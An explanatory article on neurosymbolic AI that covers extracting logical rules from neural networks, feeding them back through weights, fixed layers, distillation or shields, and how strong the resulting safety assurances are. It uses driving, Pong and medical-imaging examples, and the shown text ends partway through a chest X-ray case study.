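# Feeding extracted logical rules back into a learning system and limiting what it may decide

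## What it means to feed rules back into a learner

A neural network learns from labelled examples. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights until its answers match the labels, and the resulting model may perform very well, but nobody can read it. By contrast, anyone can read, check and dispute a logical rule such as "if the light is red, stop", but somebody has to write the rule, and something has to establish whether the light is red. Since the late 1980s, researchers have moved knowledge between the two forms, hoping to get some of the benefits of both. They derive rules from a trained model, from data or from a written policy, then use them to shape how a model trains, to judge when its output deserves trust, or to restrict which of its choices take effect.

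The learner is the model that receives the rules, usually a neural network. The rules are one kind of meta-information, meaning information about the task or the learner, other than ordinary training examples, that changes how the learner trains or how its output is used.

### Propositions and rules

A proposition is a statement that is true or false of a given case, such as "the light is red". A rule is a formula that joins propositions with "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then". *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "if it is raining and there is no roof, then the floor is wet". This is written p ∧ ¬q → r, where p stands for "it is raining", q for "there is a roof" and r for "the floor is wet". Given the truth value of each proposition, Boolean algebra determines whether the whole formula is true.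 Rules can also involve numbers, because a comparison such as "the speed is above 50 km/h" is either true or false.

Propositional logic cannot refer to objects or express "every", so each relevant fact needs its own proposition. Richer logics remove that restriction or add time, which lets an engineer write "the system must never enter an unsafe state". However, a computer can always determine whether some assignment of truth values satisfies a propositional formula, and this is not true in general of richer logics.

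Now take a driving model with a camera. At some moment it estimates three propositions: red (the light is red) at 0.6, pedestrian (someone is in the way) at 0.1, and stop (the car should stop) at 0.4. The rule is

(red ∨ pedestrian) → stop

or "if red or pedestrian, then stop". The setting comes from an example that Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, discuss; the three numbers are only illustrative.

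The rule fails only when red or pedestrian is true and stop is false. It allows stopping at a green light, so a car that never moves always satisfies it. Marra and colleagues note that satisfying constraints does not guarantee a useful design, and that overly restrictive constraints can make performance worse. The rule relates truth values, whereas the model outputs numbers between 0 and 1. Rounding each number to the nearer truth value gives "red, no pedestrian, do not stop", which violates the rule. Without rounding, the size of the violation depends on how one translates "or" and "if ... then" into arithmetic, and perhaps on a further assumption, such as that red lights and pedestrians occur independently.

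Nothing in the formula ties the word "red" to traffic lights. Grounding, the link between a proposition in a rule and what the learner detects in its input, has to come from training, labels or testing.

### Out of the model and back in

Extraction means deriving rules from a trained model, its data, its experience or a document. Injection means feeding rules back into a learner through its weights, training signal, context or output.

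The idea of combining rule insertion and rule extraction in one procedure goes back at least to *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1992), a University of Wisconsin technical report that describes three stages. First, an engineer inserts a set of rules by converting them into a neural network, so that they partly determine its connections and starting weights, as in KBANN, a system from Shavlik's own group. A standard training method such as backpropagation then refines the network by adjusting those weights on examples. Finally, an algorithm extracts rules from the trained network. Shavlik summarized the process as "approximately-correct symbolic information in, more-accurate symbolic information out".

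The rules need only be "approximately-correct" because an expert's rules about a real subject are usually incomplete and partly wrong, and a method that required perfect rules would have few uses. In the 1992 framework, the rules are a starting point that the examples can override. This suits prediction much better than safety, because a rule that training can override can't be relied on for protection.

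Shavlik gave several reasons for extracting rules from a network. People may want to know what the black box has learned, to make explicit any scientific discovery it has made, or to get explanations for its later decisions. They may also want to use the results of learning in a different system, such as a planner. This last reason is the closest to feeding rules back into a learner, because it involves using the extracted rules outside the network they came from.

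He also remarked that researchers could study the three stages independently, and they largely have. Ciatto and colleagues surveyed 249 primary works, 132 on extraction and 117 on injection, and counted none under both. They call the two activities "symbolic knowledge extraction" and "symbolic knowledge injection", and observe that the literature had rarely described either in general terms despite the number of methods.

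Extraction here covers any algorithm that takes a trained predictor and produces symbolic knowledge reflecting the predictor's behaviour with high fidelity. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the rules and the model give the same answer. The extracted rules must therefore work as a predictor themselves, so if the model classifies images, one should be able to classify images with the rules. Injection covers any algorithm that affects how a predictor reaches its answers, so that it either takes the given knowledge as an input or gives answers consistent with it. The knowledge has to be in a formal language that a machine can process, which excludes free text. A written policy therefore has to be translated into formulas first, and any error in the translation is also fed into the learner.

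*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists three current mechanisms of injection. Loss constraining adds a penalty during training whenever the network's outputs violate a formula. Structural constraining shapes part of the network so that its computation mirrors how the formula is evaluated, which is close to what Shavlik meant by insertion. Embedding turns the knowledge into arrays of numbers that the network trains on. All three act before or during training. In a broader sense, injection also includes putting rules in a language model's prompt and using rules to filter a finished model's outputs, neither of which changes the model's weights.

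Shavlik described a single pass, with rules at both ends. *Towards a Neuro-Symbolic Cycle for Human-centered Explainability* (Mileo, 2023) proposes a repeating cycle, with medical imaging as the main case. One extracts knowledge from a trained network, validates it against common sense and domain knowledge, generates explanations for human experts, maps their feedback onto the validated knowledge, and injects some of the result into a new, untrained network. This is a position paper, so the design is only a proposal. The validation step looks like the important addition, because high-fidelity extraction reproduces a model's mistakes along with its knowledge. If a network has learned to recognise a disease by the hospital's label in the corner of the scan, an accurate set of rules will include that error, and injecting the rules unchecked would train the next network to repeat it.

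Injecting rules carries a risk even when the rules look sensible. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) uses the term "neurosymbolic cycle" for adding background knowledge to a network, training it, and then extracting what it has gained. According to the paper, background knowledge that completely contradicts the data makes a useful network less likely.

The whole procedure has no single established name, and its parts are spread across three literatures. Most of the work on extraction and injection belongs to neurosymbolic AI, a loosely defined field that combines neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. Saker, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, noted that the term has several competing spellings and that a lot of relevant work does not use it. *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) notes that the field has no generally accepted formal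 definition and proposes one, in which inference combines a logic function with a belief function. In the driving example, the logic function would mark which combinations of red, pedestrian and stop the rule permits, and the belief function would supply weights from the model's estimates. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, use "bidirectional learning" for systems that evolve their knowledge as they learn, including programs that learn rules from a database of facts and then apply those rules to the same database to infer new facts.

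The other two literatures are safe reinforcement learning and machine metacognition. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial, error and reward, and safe reinforcement learning studies how to keep the trials and errors within limits. Metacognition, a term from developmental psychology, means reasoning about an agent's own internal processes. In machine learning, the term has come to include a more modest practice, which *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge* (2024) describes as training a secondary model to identify the first model's failures.

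### Three uses of one rule

The same formula can be used in quite different ways, including as a training signal. Whenever the driving model's estimates conflict with "if red or pedestrian, then stop", the training procedure adds a penalty, and the weights shift to make such conflicts rarer. The rule is then a soft constraint, meaning that violations are penalized but remain possible. After training, the formula is no longer used, and only its effect on the weights remains. Marra and colleagues distinguish sharply between encouraging compliance and enforcing it, because a penalty permits trade-offs against other goals and does not guarantee compliance on future inputs.

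A rule can also serve as a warning that the learner may be wrong, without changing its weights or output. Suppose the rule is that a car stops at a red light. If the model gives red a probability of 0.6 and stop 0.4, at least one estimate is probably wrong, and the car can slow down or hand control to a person. The rule does not identify which estimate is wrong, since the light may be green and "do not stop" may be correct. Warning rules can also be learned from data instead of coming from an expert. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) reviews methods that learn the conditions under which a given model tends to be wrong and express them as rules.

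The remaining use of a rule is to limit the learner's scope, meaning the set of cases and actions in which its own choice takes effect. Here "drive on" is removed from the available actions whenever red or pedestrian holds, even if the model would have chosen it. This makes the rule a hard constraint, one the system cannot violate because some component removes or corrects the violating outputs. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys agents that may execute only actions that a separate check has verified as safe. A component that blocks or replaces actions from which a safety rule could later be broken is called a shield. The check must never approve an unsafe action, but it may reject a safe one, so the learner loses some harmless options along with the dangerous ones.

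In practice, researchers combine these uses. Shakarian and colleagues report a case in which researchers took rules learned as error warnings, added them to the training loss and retrained the model, which improved its performance. Krasowski and colleagues trained agents to balance a pendulum and stabilise a small four-rotor aircraft, with a safety check limiting what the agents could do. The agents trained better when each intervention by the check also reduced their reward, because the penalty taught them to need the check less.

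### How strong the assurance is, and what it rests on

When an engineer claims that the driving model obeys the rule, the weakest version of the claim is a measurement on test data, such as two violations in 10,000 recorded scenes. Soft constraints normally support only this version. The penalty may have reduced violations enormously, but the count is the only evidence of that. Krasowski and colleagues find that most research on safe reinforcement learning treats safety this way. A decent reason for doing so is that the approach needs no explicit model of the environment.

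A stronger claim holds with a stated probability. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write a safety constraint as a quantity c that is zero or less whenever the system is safe, and require at each time step k that

Pr(cₖ ≤ 0) ≥ p

for some chosen p. It is worth checking what exactly the probability covers. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a requirement that the system stay in the safe set over the entire run with probability at least 1 − δ, and this asks for much more than the same figure step by step. With p = 0.99 at each step and 100 independent steps, the chance of a run without any violation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Other methods bound only the expected total of violations, which allows a few terrible runs if enough of the rest are clean.

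The strongest claim is that cₖ ≤ 0 at every step by construction, meaning that the system's design makes a violating output impossible. For example, the output layer can give zero probability to every forbidden combination.

Surveys draw the scale slightly differently. Brunke and colleagues call the lowest of their three levels "constraint satisfaction encouraged", which describes what the designer did, whereas "measured on test data" describes what is known afterwards. The difference matters because a model can satisfy the constraints consistently without any encouragement, or break them often despite heavy penalties.

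Each of these claims depends on assumptions. The test count is informative only if future scenes resemble the recorded ones, and the stated probability is reliable only if the engineer described the uncertainty correctly. The guarantee by construction needs the most assumptions, starting with the specification, which is the complete set of rules the system has to satisfy and the assumptions they rest on. If the specification does not capture what people wanted, a system can provably satisfy it and still do the wrong thing. Krasowski and colleagues also require a model of the system and its surroundings that covers all behaviour relevant to safety, including the uncertainties, and they state that the methods do not apply where no such model exists. They add that engineers often weaken the specification to "legal" safety, which does not count an unavoidable violation as unsafe if somebody else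 caused it, even when the violation is a car collision.

The assumption most relevant to the driving example concerns perception. Brunke and colleagues assume direct, possibly noisy, measurements of the robot's state and set aside the problem of estimating it. Krasowski and colleagues assume that the state is fully observable with bounded precision. Both assumptions are reasonable ways to make the mathematics tractable, but the resulting guarantee does not cover the camera. If a layer forces the car to stop whenever the model reports red, the formula will always be satisfied, even when the model reports green at a red light and the car drives through the junction. A count of violations on real roads, checked against what the lights actually showed, would include that failure, although a count is nominally a weaker form of assurance than a formal guarantee.

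## Extracting rules and checking that they are true of the model

Ciatto and colleagues call an extraction method decompositional if it uses a trained model's internal parameters, such as connection weights, and pedagogical if it uses only the model's outputs. Nearly half of the 132 extraction methods in their survey are pedagogical. These work in principle on any trained predictor, whereas each decompositional method suits only one type of model. Most of the surveyed methods produce propositional rules. They found runnable software for only 27 of the 132.

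### Reading rules from weights

One of the first decompositional methods grew out of KBANN, the system from Shavlik's group that turns an expert's rules into a network. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) describes the method as using a hidden unit's weights to extract rules of the form "if M of these N conditions hold, then the unit is active".

An M-of-N rule is shorthand for a longer formula. "At least 2 of A, B and C" means (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C) ∨ (B ∧ C), and "at least 5 of 10" replaces 252 combinations. The form suits neural networks because a unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. If the weights are all equal, only the number of true inputs matters.

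Take a unit with five inputs, A to E, each of which is 1 if some proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose the weights are 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 0.1 and −0.1, and the threshold is 3.6. The first three weights are similar, so we replace each with their average, 2.0. The last two are too small to change the outcome, so we drop them. Any two of A, B and C now total 4.0, which is above the threshold, while one alone gives only 2.0. The rule is therefore "if at least 2 of A, B and C are true, the unit is active", and in this case it matches the original unit exactly. Repeating these steps for every unit gives a chain of rules from the inputs to the final answer, with the hidden units as intermediate propositions.

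The averaging can also introduce errors. If the first three weights were 2.6, 1.9 and 1.5, their average would still be 2.0 and the rule would not change. But B and C together would contribute only 3.4, so the real unit would stay inactive when the rule makes it active. Many units vary smoothly between off and on, and a rule has to treat an output of 0.6 as one or the other.

To understand the extracted rules, a reader also needs to know what each hidden unit represents. In a KBANN network, many hidden units start out as propositions from the expert's rules, so the extracted rules can use the expert's terms if training has not changed what those units respond to. In an ordinary network, an extracted rule may be "if 2 of units 4, 9 and 17 are active", which is a valid formula but almost meaningless to a reader.

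Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, reported that their extracted rules closely matched the networks' accuracy and were better than rules from methods that refine symbolic rules directly. Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* took its test problems from molecular biology. Equal accuracy is limited evidence that the rules reproduce a network's individual decisions, because two classifiers that are each right 90 per cent of the time can still disagree in up to 20 per cent of cases.

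### Fitting a tree to the network's answers

A decision tree applies a series of tests, each comparing one number with a threshold, until it reaches a leaf that contains an answer. Every path from the top to a leaf is an if-then rule, so a tree fitted to a network's answers is a readable surrogate for the network, at least if the tree is small.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which fits a decision tree to a policy, the function that chooses an agent's action in each state. VIPER was meant for verification more than explanation. A computer can check a tree much faster than a neural network, so the plan was to train a network on the task, copy its behaviour into a tree, and prove properties of the tree. Ciatto and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no extraction method tailored to reinforcement learning,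 but VIPER appears to be one.

VIPER first has the network play games and records its action in every state. CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm, fits a tree to these records. Then the tree plays, and the network labels each state the tree reaches with the action the network would have taken there. The tree needs these labels because its mistakes lead to states that the network would never have visited, and it has to learn how to act in those too. VIPER adds the new records to the old ones, fits another tree, and repeats. Finally, it keeps the tree that performs best.

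So far this is DAGGER, an earlier imitation-learning algorithm. VIPER's addition is to train more heavily on states where a bad choice is expensive. It samples each recorded state s in proportion to

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the total reward to expect if the network carries on from s as usual, and Q(s, a) is the total to expect if the agent takes action a first and the network takes over afterwards. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst available action. In Pong it should be close to zero when the ball is far away and moving off, and large when the paddle is about to miss.

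Bastani and colleagues justify the weighting with a constructed example. The best policy walks left along a row of states and, at one state, steps down to collect a reward of T. A policy that always goes left matches the best policy everywhere along its path except at that state, and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right differs from the best policy almost everywhere, but it reaches another reward that is less than 1 below T. Counting matching actions therefore ranks the policy that earns nothing far above the one that earns almost T.

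"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" also proves that a version of the algorithm earns nearly as much total reward as the network if the training error is small and the loss is convex, which roughly means that it has no false minima. The loss for decision trees is not convex, so the proof does not cover VIPER itself, and the evidence for VIPER is experimental.

On Atari Pong, VIPER produced a 769-node tree that matched the network's perfect score of 21, while DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes to do the same. The tree received the positions and velocities of the ball and paddle, which a separate program had already extracted from the screen. On a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, against 4,189 for the network. A tree that size is too large for people to read in practice, but a computer can still check it. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies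 for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that they perform poorly when they approximate the original policy badly.

Bastani and colleagues demonstrated the verification step on a toy version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, where they wanted to prove that the tree never loses. They assumed that the ball starts in the upper half of the screen with a vertical speed above a fixed minimum. They then only had to show that the ball always returns to the upper half within 40 steps, because the same argument applies from there. Each leaf of the tree covers a region with straight edges and the ball moves in straight lines, so the claim reduces to linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". Z3, a general-purpose solver, can then search for a starting position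 that makes the claim false.

Z3 found a losing start for the 31-node tree, which had played perfectly in testing. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding one node at the top that takes a safer action in that region. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. After either repair, Z3 proved that no losing start remained, and each run took less than five seconds.

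The proof requires an exact model of how the ball moves. Bastani and colleagues had no such model for the real Atari game, so there they checked only how far the inputs could shift before the tree changed its action. They also found that a controller can score perfectly and still lack the property one wants. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, both the network and its tree earned the maximum reward, but neither was stable in the engineering sense of settling towards the upright position. To get a provably stable tree, they had to extract it from a different controller designed for stability.

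### Mining rules from data

Rules can also be extracted directly from data, without a trained model. *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2025) presents NetNomos, which extracts rules from records of computer-network traffic so that a generative model can later be made to satisfy them. Internet protocols, physical limits and local configuration all constrain what traffic can look like. NetNomos assumes that each record satisfies these hidden constraints, and searches for formulas that are true of every record.

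NetNomos searches for rules built from comparisons between one field of a record and a constant, another field, or an aggregate such as a sum. A type check excludes meaningless comparisons, such as a number of bytes with a duration. NetNomos joins the comparisons with logical connectives into formulas with at most 12 parts. A rule can apply to every record and can also require that something happen at some point within a short window.

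Learning arbitrary rules in first-order logic, which has "every" and "some", is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it in every case. NetNomos avoids this problem by giving every field a finite range and every window a finite length, so that it can write out each "some" as a list of alternatives. For example, the rule "if there is congestion during a 50-millisecond window, then in some millisecond the traffic reaches half the link's capacity" becomes "there is no congestion, or the traffic reaches half capacity in millisecond 1, or in millisecond 2", and so on up to 50. The new formula is long, but it is purely propositional and has the same meaning as the original.

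It also makes the search easier. A rule is now a list of alternatives, and it is consistent with the data if every record satisfies at least one of them. NetNomos goes through the data once and notes which records satisfy each alternative. It then looks for a set of alternatives that covers every record and includes no unnecessary ones, since each extra alternative weakens the rule. In a five-record illustration from the paper, the burst of traffic covers three records and "no congestion" covers the other two, which gives the congestion rule above. This is the minimal hitting set problem, which is still hard in general, but NetNomos no longer has to rescan millions of records for every candidate formula.

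Hè and colleagues ran NetNomos for 24 hours on each of four datasets. The number of rules it found ranged from 1,203 for traffic in a company network to 50,989 for an internet backbone. To test it, they translated known rules from protocol standards and earlier papers into logic by hand and checked whether each one followed from the rules NetNomos had found. One of these known rules is that records of traffic that does not use TCP, the internet's main transport protocol, contain no TCP flags. NetNomos missed two of the 33 known rules for a set of Netflix traffic and six of those for the backbone, and recovered almost all the others.

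A mined rule can fit every record and still be meaningless. Hè and colleagues used the language model GPT-4.1 to pick out the meaningful rules, and it discarded between 88 and 96 per cent of the rules NetNomos had found. In a test with known answers and access to reference documents, at least 98.1 per cent of the rules it kept were meaningful, but it also discarded roughly a quarter or more of the meaningful ones.

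The filter may not work this well in practice. Hè and colleagues made the meaningless rules for the test by swapping the halves of good rules. One result was "if the source port is 80, then the source port is not 433", which no record could violate. Such rules may be easier to spot than rules that hold by coincidence. On the backbone data, the filter kept 6,130 rules. At the error rates from the test, that would mean the data contained at least 7,600 meaningful rules, whereas the hand-written benchmark had about 30. Many of the extra rules may be variants of one another, but it is also quite possible that the filter lets through more meaningless rules than the test suggests.

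A meaningful rule can still be true only because of how the data was collected. One benchmark rule is that no traffic passes between two public internet addresses. It held in the company's records because the recording device was behind the company's gateway, but it would be false almost anywhere else. Rules mined from people's stated preferences, or from an agent's past attempts, have the same limitation.

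### Fidelity, accuracy, coverage and consistency

Fidelity measures how closely the rules match the model. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the rules give the correct answer, whether or not the model does. Coverage is the share of cases in which the rules give any answer. Rules are consistent with a set of records if no record violates them.

Suppose the driving model has learned to stop at red lights but ignores pedestrians. The table shows its action in four scenes, along with the action given by each of three possible rule sets.

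| Scene | Correct action | Model's action | Stop if red, otherwise drive | Stop if red or pedestrian, otherwise drive | Stop if red and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, road clear | stop | stop | stop | stop | no answer |
| Red light, pedestrian | stop | stop | stop | stop | stop |
| Green light, pedestrian | stop | drive | drive | stop | no answer |
| Green light, road clear | drive | drive | drive | drive | no answer |
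| Fidelity | | | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Accuracy | | | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Coverage | | | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Consistent with correct actions | | | no | yes | yes |

"Stop if red, otherwise drive" describes this model perfectly, but it is a terrible rule for driving because it ignores pedestrians. An auditor should want this rule because it exposes the fault, but injecting it into another model would copy the fault. The rule to inject is "Stop if red or pedestrian, otherwise drive", even though it misdescribes this model. "Stop if red and pedestrian" never contradicts the correct action, but only because it gives an answer in just one of the four scenes. Leaving out the other three raises both its fidelity and its accuracy from 1 of 4 to 1 of 1, so a fidelity figure means little unless coverage is reported with it.

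Researchers use these words in different ways. Hè and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of benchmark rules that follow from the mined ones. Ciatto and colleagues use "consistency" for how well a model takes account of rules after injection.

### Checking a rule for every input

All of these scores come from a finite set of cases, but a rule used to support a safety claim should hold for every possible input. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) analyzes how hard that is to check. The rules have the form φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), meaning that whenever the input x meets condition φ, the network's output N(x) meets condition ψ. The main results concern ReLU networks, a very common type in which each unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise.

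Wurm proves that checking whether a rule is true of a model is co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is essentially an input for which the rule fails. "Complete" means the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP, so a fast method for checking rules would give fast methods for all of them. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. The result covers propositional rules, M-of-N rules, and rules about whether an output rises with an input.

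The proof uses 3SAT, the well-known hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause has three parts, such as "a or b or not c". Wurm shows how to turn any such list into a ReLU network and a rule about it.

For each variable, the network has one input between 0 and 1 and two units, which stand for the variable and its negation. At input 1, the first unit is 1 and the second is 0. At input 0, these values are swapped, and at one half both are 0. Each clause has a unit that adds up the clause's three parts and caps the total at 1, so it can reach 1 only if at least one part is above 0. The output unit adds up the clause units and subtracts one less than the number of clauses. With 20 clauses it subtracts 19, so the output reaches 1 only if all 20 clause units are at 1.

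The rule to check is "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". If some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses, feeding it in as ones and zeros makes the output exactly 1, and the rule fails. If no choice does, at least one clause unit always falls short and the rule holds. Fractional inputs such as 0.7 cannot make the output 1 in this case, because rounding them to 0 or 1 would then give a satisfying choice. Anyone who could quickly check even this very simple rule could therefore quickly solve 3SAT, so all of the difficulty comes from the network.

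The result means that no verifier can be both always correct and always fast, unless every problem in co-NP can be solved quickly, which most computer scientists believe is false. A particular rule about a particular network may still be easy to check. Once one fixes which units are active, a ReLU network is a linear function, and one can check the rule quickly by solving linear inequalities. But 100 units have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of activity. Practical verifiers are designed to rule out many patterns at once, and how well this works depends on the network and the rule.

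Verification times varied widely when Bastani and colleagues used Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks, on a network that plays Pong. At each of five states, they measured how far the inputs could shift before the network's action changed. Four of the checks took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and the fifth had not finished after an hour. The same measurement on the 769-node tree took less than three seconds per state, because it only requires going through the leaves to find the nearest one with a different action. These timings are from 2018 and are a poor guide to current tools, but the worst-case result applies to any tool.

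Sampling is an alternative that takes less computation. If a rule holds for 10,000 random inputs, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails for less than about 0.03 per cent of inputs drawn in the same way. But if only one assignment of true and false to 30 variables satisfies a list of clauses, a random assignment has about one chance in a billion of being the right one. The 0.03 per cent estimate also does not apply to inputs chosen by an attacker, who would not search at random.

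Wurm also asks whether a set of rules can describe a network completely, meaning that only one function obeys them all. No finite set of propositional or M-of-N rules can do this for the numerical output of a ReLU network unless the output never changes. Wherever the output slopes, there is a small region in which each rule's condition either holds throughout or fails throughout, so one can rearrange the outputs slightly within that region without breaking any rule. The limit is less serious for a network that only chooses between classes, because a finite, though possibly enormous, number of regions with flat sides can describe its choices exactly.

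### Why a proof about the tree does not cover the network

Suppose a solver has proved that a tree never takes a forbidden action, and the tree agrees with the network in 99.9 per cent of test cases. The network may still take the forbidden action in the states where the two disagree. The proof covers the tree's action in every state, but it doesn't extend to the network, because the agreement between them was measured only on a sample.

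A weaker guarantee does carry over to the network. The network can break the rule only where it disagrees with the tree, so in this example it breaks the rule in at most about 0.1 per cent of cases like those in the test. For a controller that makes ten decisions a second, this allows about one violation every 100 seconds. The bound holds only if the test cases come from states that the network itself reaches. It fails for a property that extends over time, such as never losing the game, because a single different action can lead to states that the tree would never have entered.

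Proving that the network and the tree agree everywhere would close the gap, but it requires proving, for each leaf of the tree, that the network chooses the leaf's action throughout the leaf's region. Each of these claims is a rule about the network, so proving it is the same co-NP-complete problem that using the tree was meant to avoid.

Faults do not reliably carry over between the tree and the network either. In toy Pong, Z3 found a starting position from which the tree loses, but the original network handled it correctly. Bastani and colleagues add that they cannot tell whether the network loses from other starting positions.

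Their solution is to discard the network and use the tree as the controller. The proof then applies to the system that runs, subject to the assumptions about how the ball moves. The tree can perform worse than the network, although it lost nothing in Pong and about 4 per cent of the reward for the running robot. It also needs inputs that somebody has already turned into meaningful numbers, which a car's camera does not supply.

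## Returning rules through training

Where a tree cannot replace a network, the rules have to go back into a network. Engineers can write them into the network's starting weights, build them in as fixed layers, train the network to imitate a teacher that follows them, or penalise the network for breaking them. Only fixed layers guarantee that the finished system keeps the rules.

### Rules as starting weights

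KBANN gives the network the same structure as the rules. As Shavlik describes it, final conclusions become output units, intermediate conclusions become hidden units, and known facts become inputs. Each condition of a rule becomes a connection with a large weight. KBANN also includes connections with weights near zero, so that training can add information missing from the rules.

For the driving rule, a single output unit for "stop" is enough. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a weight of 4 from both red and pedestrian, and a threshold of 2. Either input alone activates it. With the model's estimates of 0.6 for red and 0.1 for pedestrian, the total is 2.8. A standard smooth unit turns the excess of 0.8 over the threshold into an output of about 0.69, so the network leans towards stopping before it has trained on any examples. But if many training examples show drivers passing red lights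 at empty junctions, the weight on red can fall below 2, and a red light alone will no longer activate the unit.

Shavlik reports a test on promoters, the places in DNA where gene expression begins. The test used 106 sequences from the bacterium *E. coli*, half of them promoters. Each method classified every sequence after training on the other 105. KBANN made 4 errors, an ordinary network with the same number of hidden units made 8, and a decision-tree learner made 19. The biologists' rules alone had an error rate of 50 per cent because they were so strict that no sequence matched them exactly. Although useless as a classifier, they were a good starting point because they indicated which positions in the DNA matter and how to combine them.

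A difference of four sequences is weak evidence by itself, but Shavlik describes similar results on four problems, with a statistically significant advantage for KBANN when there were few training examples. The ordinary network caught up where researchers could collect enough examples. He suggests thinking of a set of rules as equivalent to some number of examples.

Geoffrey Towell, who developed KBANN with Shavlik, also deliberately damaged the rules. KBANN kept its advantage over the ordinary network until he had added enough irrelevant conditions to lengthen the rules by about half, but lost it after he had deleted about a quarter of the conditions. Shrinking a harmful weight during training is apparently easier than learning a missing condition. An engineer who trusts the rules can make the weights decay towards their initial values instead of towards zero, but enough contrary examples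 will still override the rules.

### Rules as fixed layers

In *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), Alsowail, Ho and Mackie take the opposite approach and fix the rules permanently. They train an ordinary network on medical records, fit a decision tree to its answers, and turn each path through the tree into a rule. NeuralLog, a system that compiles logic programs into networks, then builds a new network from the rules. A layer multiplies the truth values of the conditions within each rule. Two rules for the same class, with truth values a and b, combine as a + b − ab. If "red" has a truth value of 0.6 and "pedestrian" 0.1, then "red or pedestrian" has 0.64. Only the rules contribute to the answer, so the new network cannot make a prediction that they do not support.

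This guarantee covers the rebuilt network but not the original, which the tree only approximates. Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity but give no value for it. A prediction can also follow from the rules and still be wrong. On a breast cancer dataset, the original network was right in 94 per cent of cases and the 14 extracted rules in 89 per cent. Keeping only four of the rules raised this to 92 per cent. On a diabetes dataset, the network scored 77 per cent, all 31 rules 72 per cent, and the best eight 73 per cent. Alsowail and colleagues mention only a training set and a test set, so the test cases may have helped to select the rules. If so, the figures for the smaller rule sets are somewhat optimistic.

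Backpropagation cannot adjust the thresholds in Alsowail and colleagues' rules, even though they call the layers differentiable. Their code for "this measurement exceeds the threshold" returns exactly 0 or 1, and a small change to the threshold almost never changes that answer, so the gradient is zero. This makes the rules stable, but it also means that the network cannot correct a badly placed threshold as KBANN might.

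### Imitating a teacher that follows the rules

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (2016) builds the teacher from the student. At each training step, it shifts the student's current probabilities towards answers that satisfy the rules. The student then trains on a mixture of these shifted probabilities and the true labels. *A Roadmap to Domain Knowledge Integration in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that the teacher and the student learn simultaneously, unlike in the distillation that inspired this method.

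Suppose the light is certainly red, and the student gives "stop" a probability of 0.4 and "drive" 0.6. The teacher multiplies the probability of the forbidden answer by e^(−Cλ), where λ is the confidence in the rule and C sets the overall strength. If Cλ is 2, then 0.6 becomes 0.081. After rescaling the two probabilities to add up to 1, the teacher gives "stop" 0.83, and the student trains towards that figure.

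The confidence value allows rules with exceptions. In sentiment analysis, for example, a sentence "A but B" usually takes its overall sentiment from B. *Feature Extraction Functions for Neural Logic Rule Learning* (2020) discusses an "A-but-B" rule with a confidence of 1. Early in training, the student's predictions are poor, and so are those of a teacher built from them. The 2016 method therefore relies more on the true labels at first and gradually shifts towards the teacher.

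After training, one can use either the teacher or the student, and *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* reports that the teacher generally performs better. This is expected because the teacher still applies the rules to each new input, while the student relies only on its weights.

### The full cycle on chest X-rays

A teacher can also consist of rules alone. Ngan, Phelan and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Neural-Symbolic Cycle*, extracted rules from a network, had an expert edit them, and trained a new network on the edited rules. The task was to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. The first network, trained on 400 images, reached 96.2 per cent accuracy.

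The extraction method treated each of the network's internal image filters as a proposition that was true when the filter's response was above its average over the training images. It then fitted a small decision tree to the network's answers. The resulting rules were 94.5 per cent accurate and agreed with the network in 98.2 per cent of cases.

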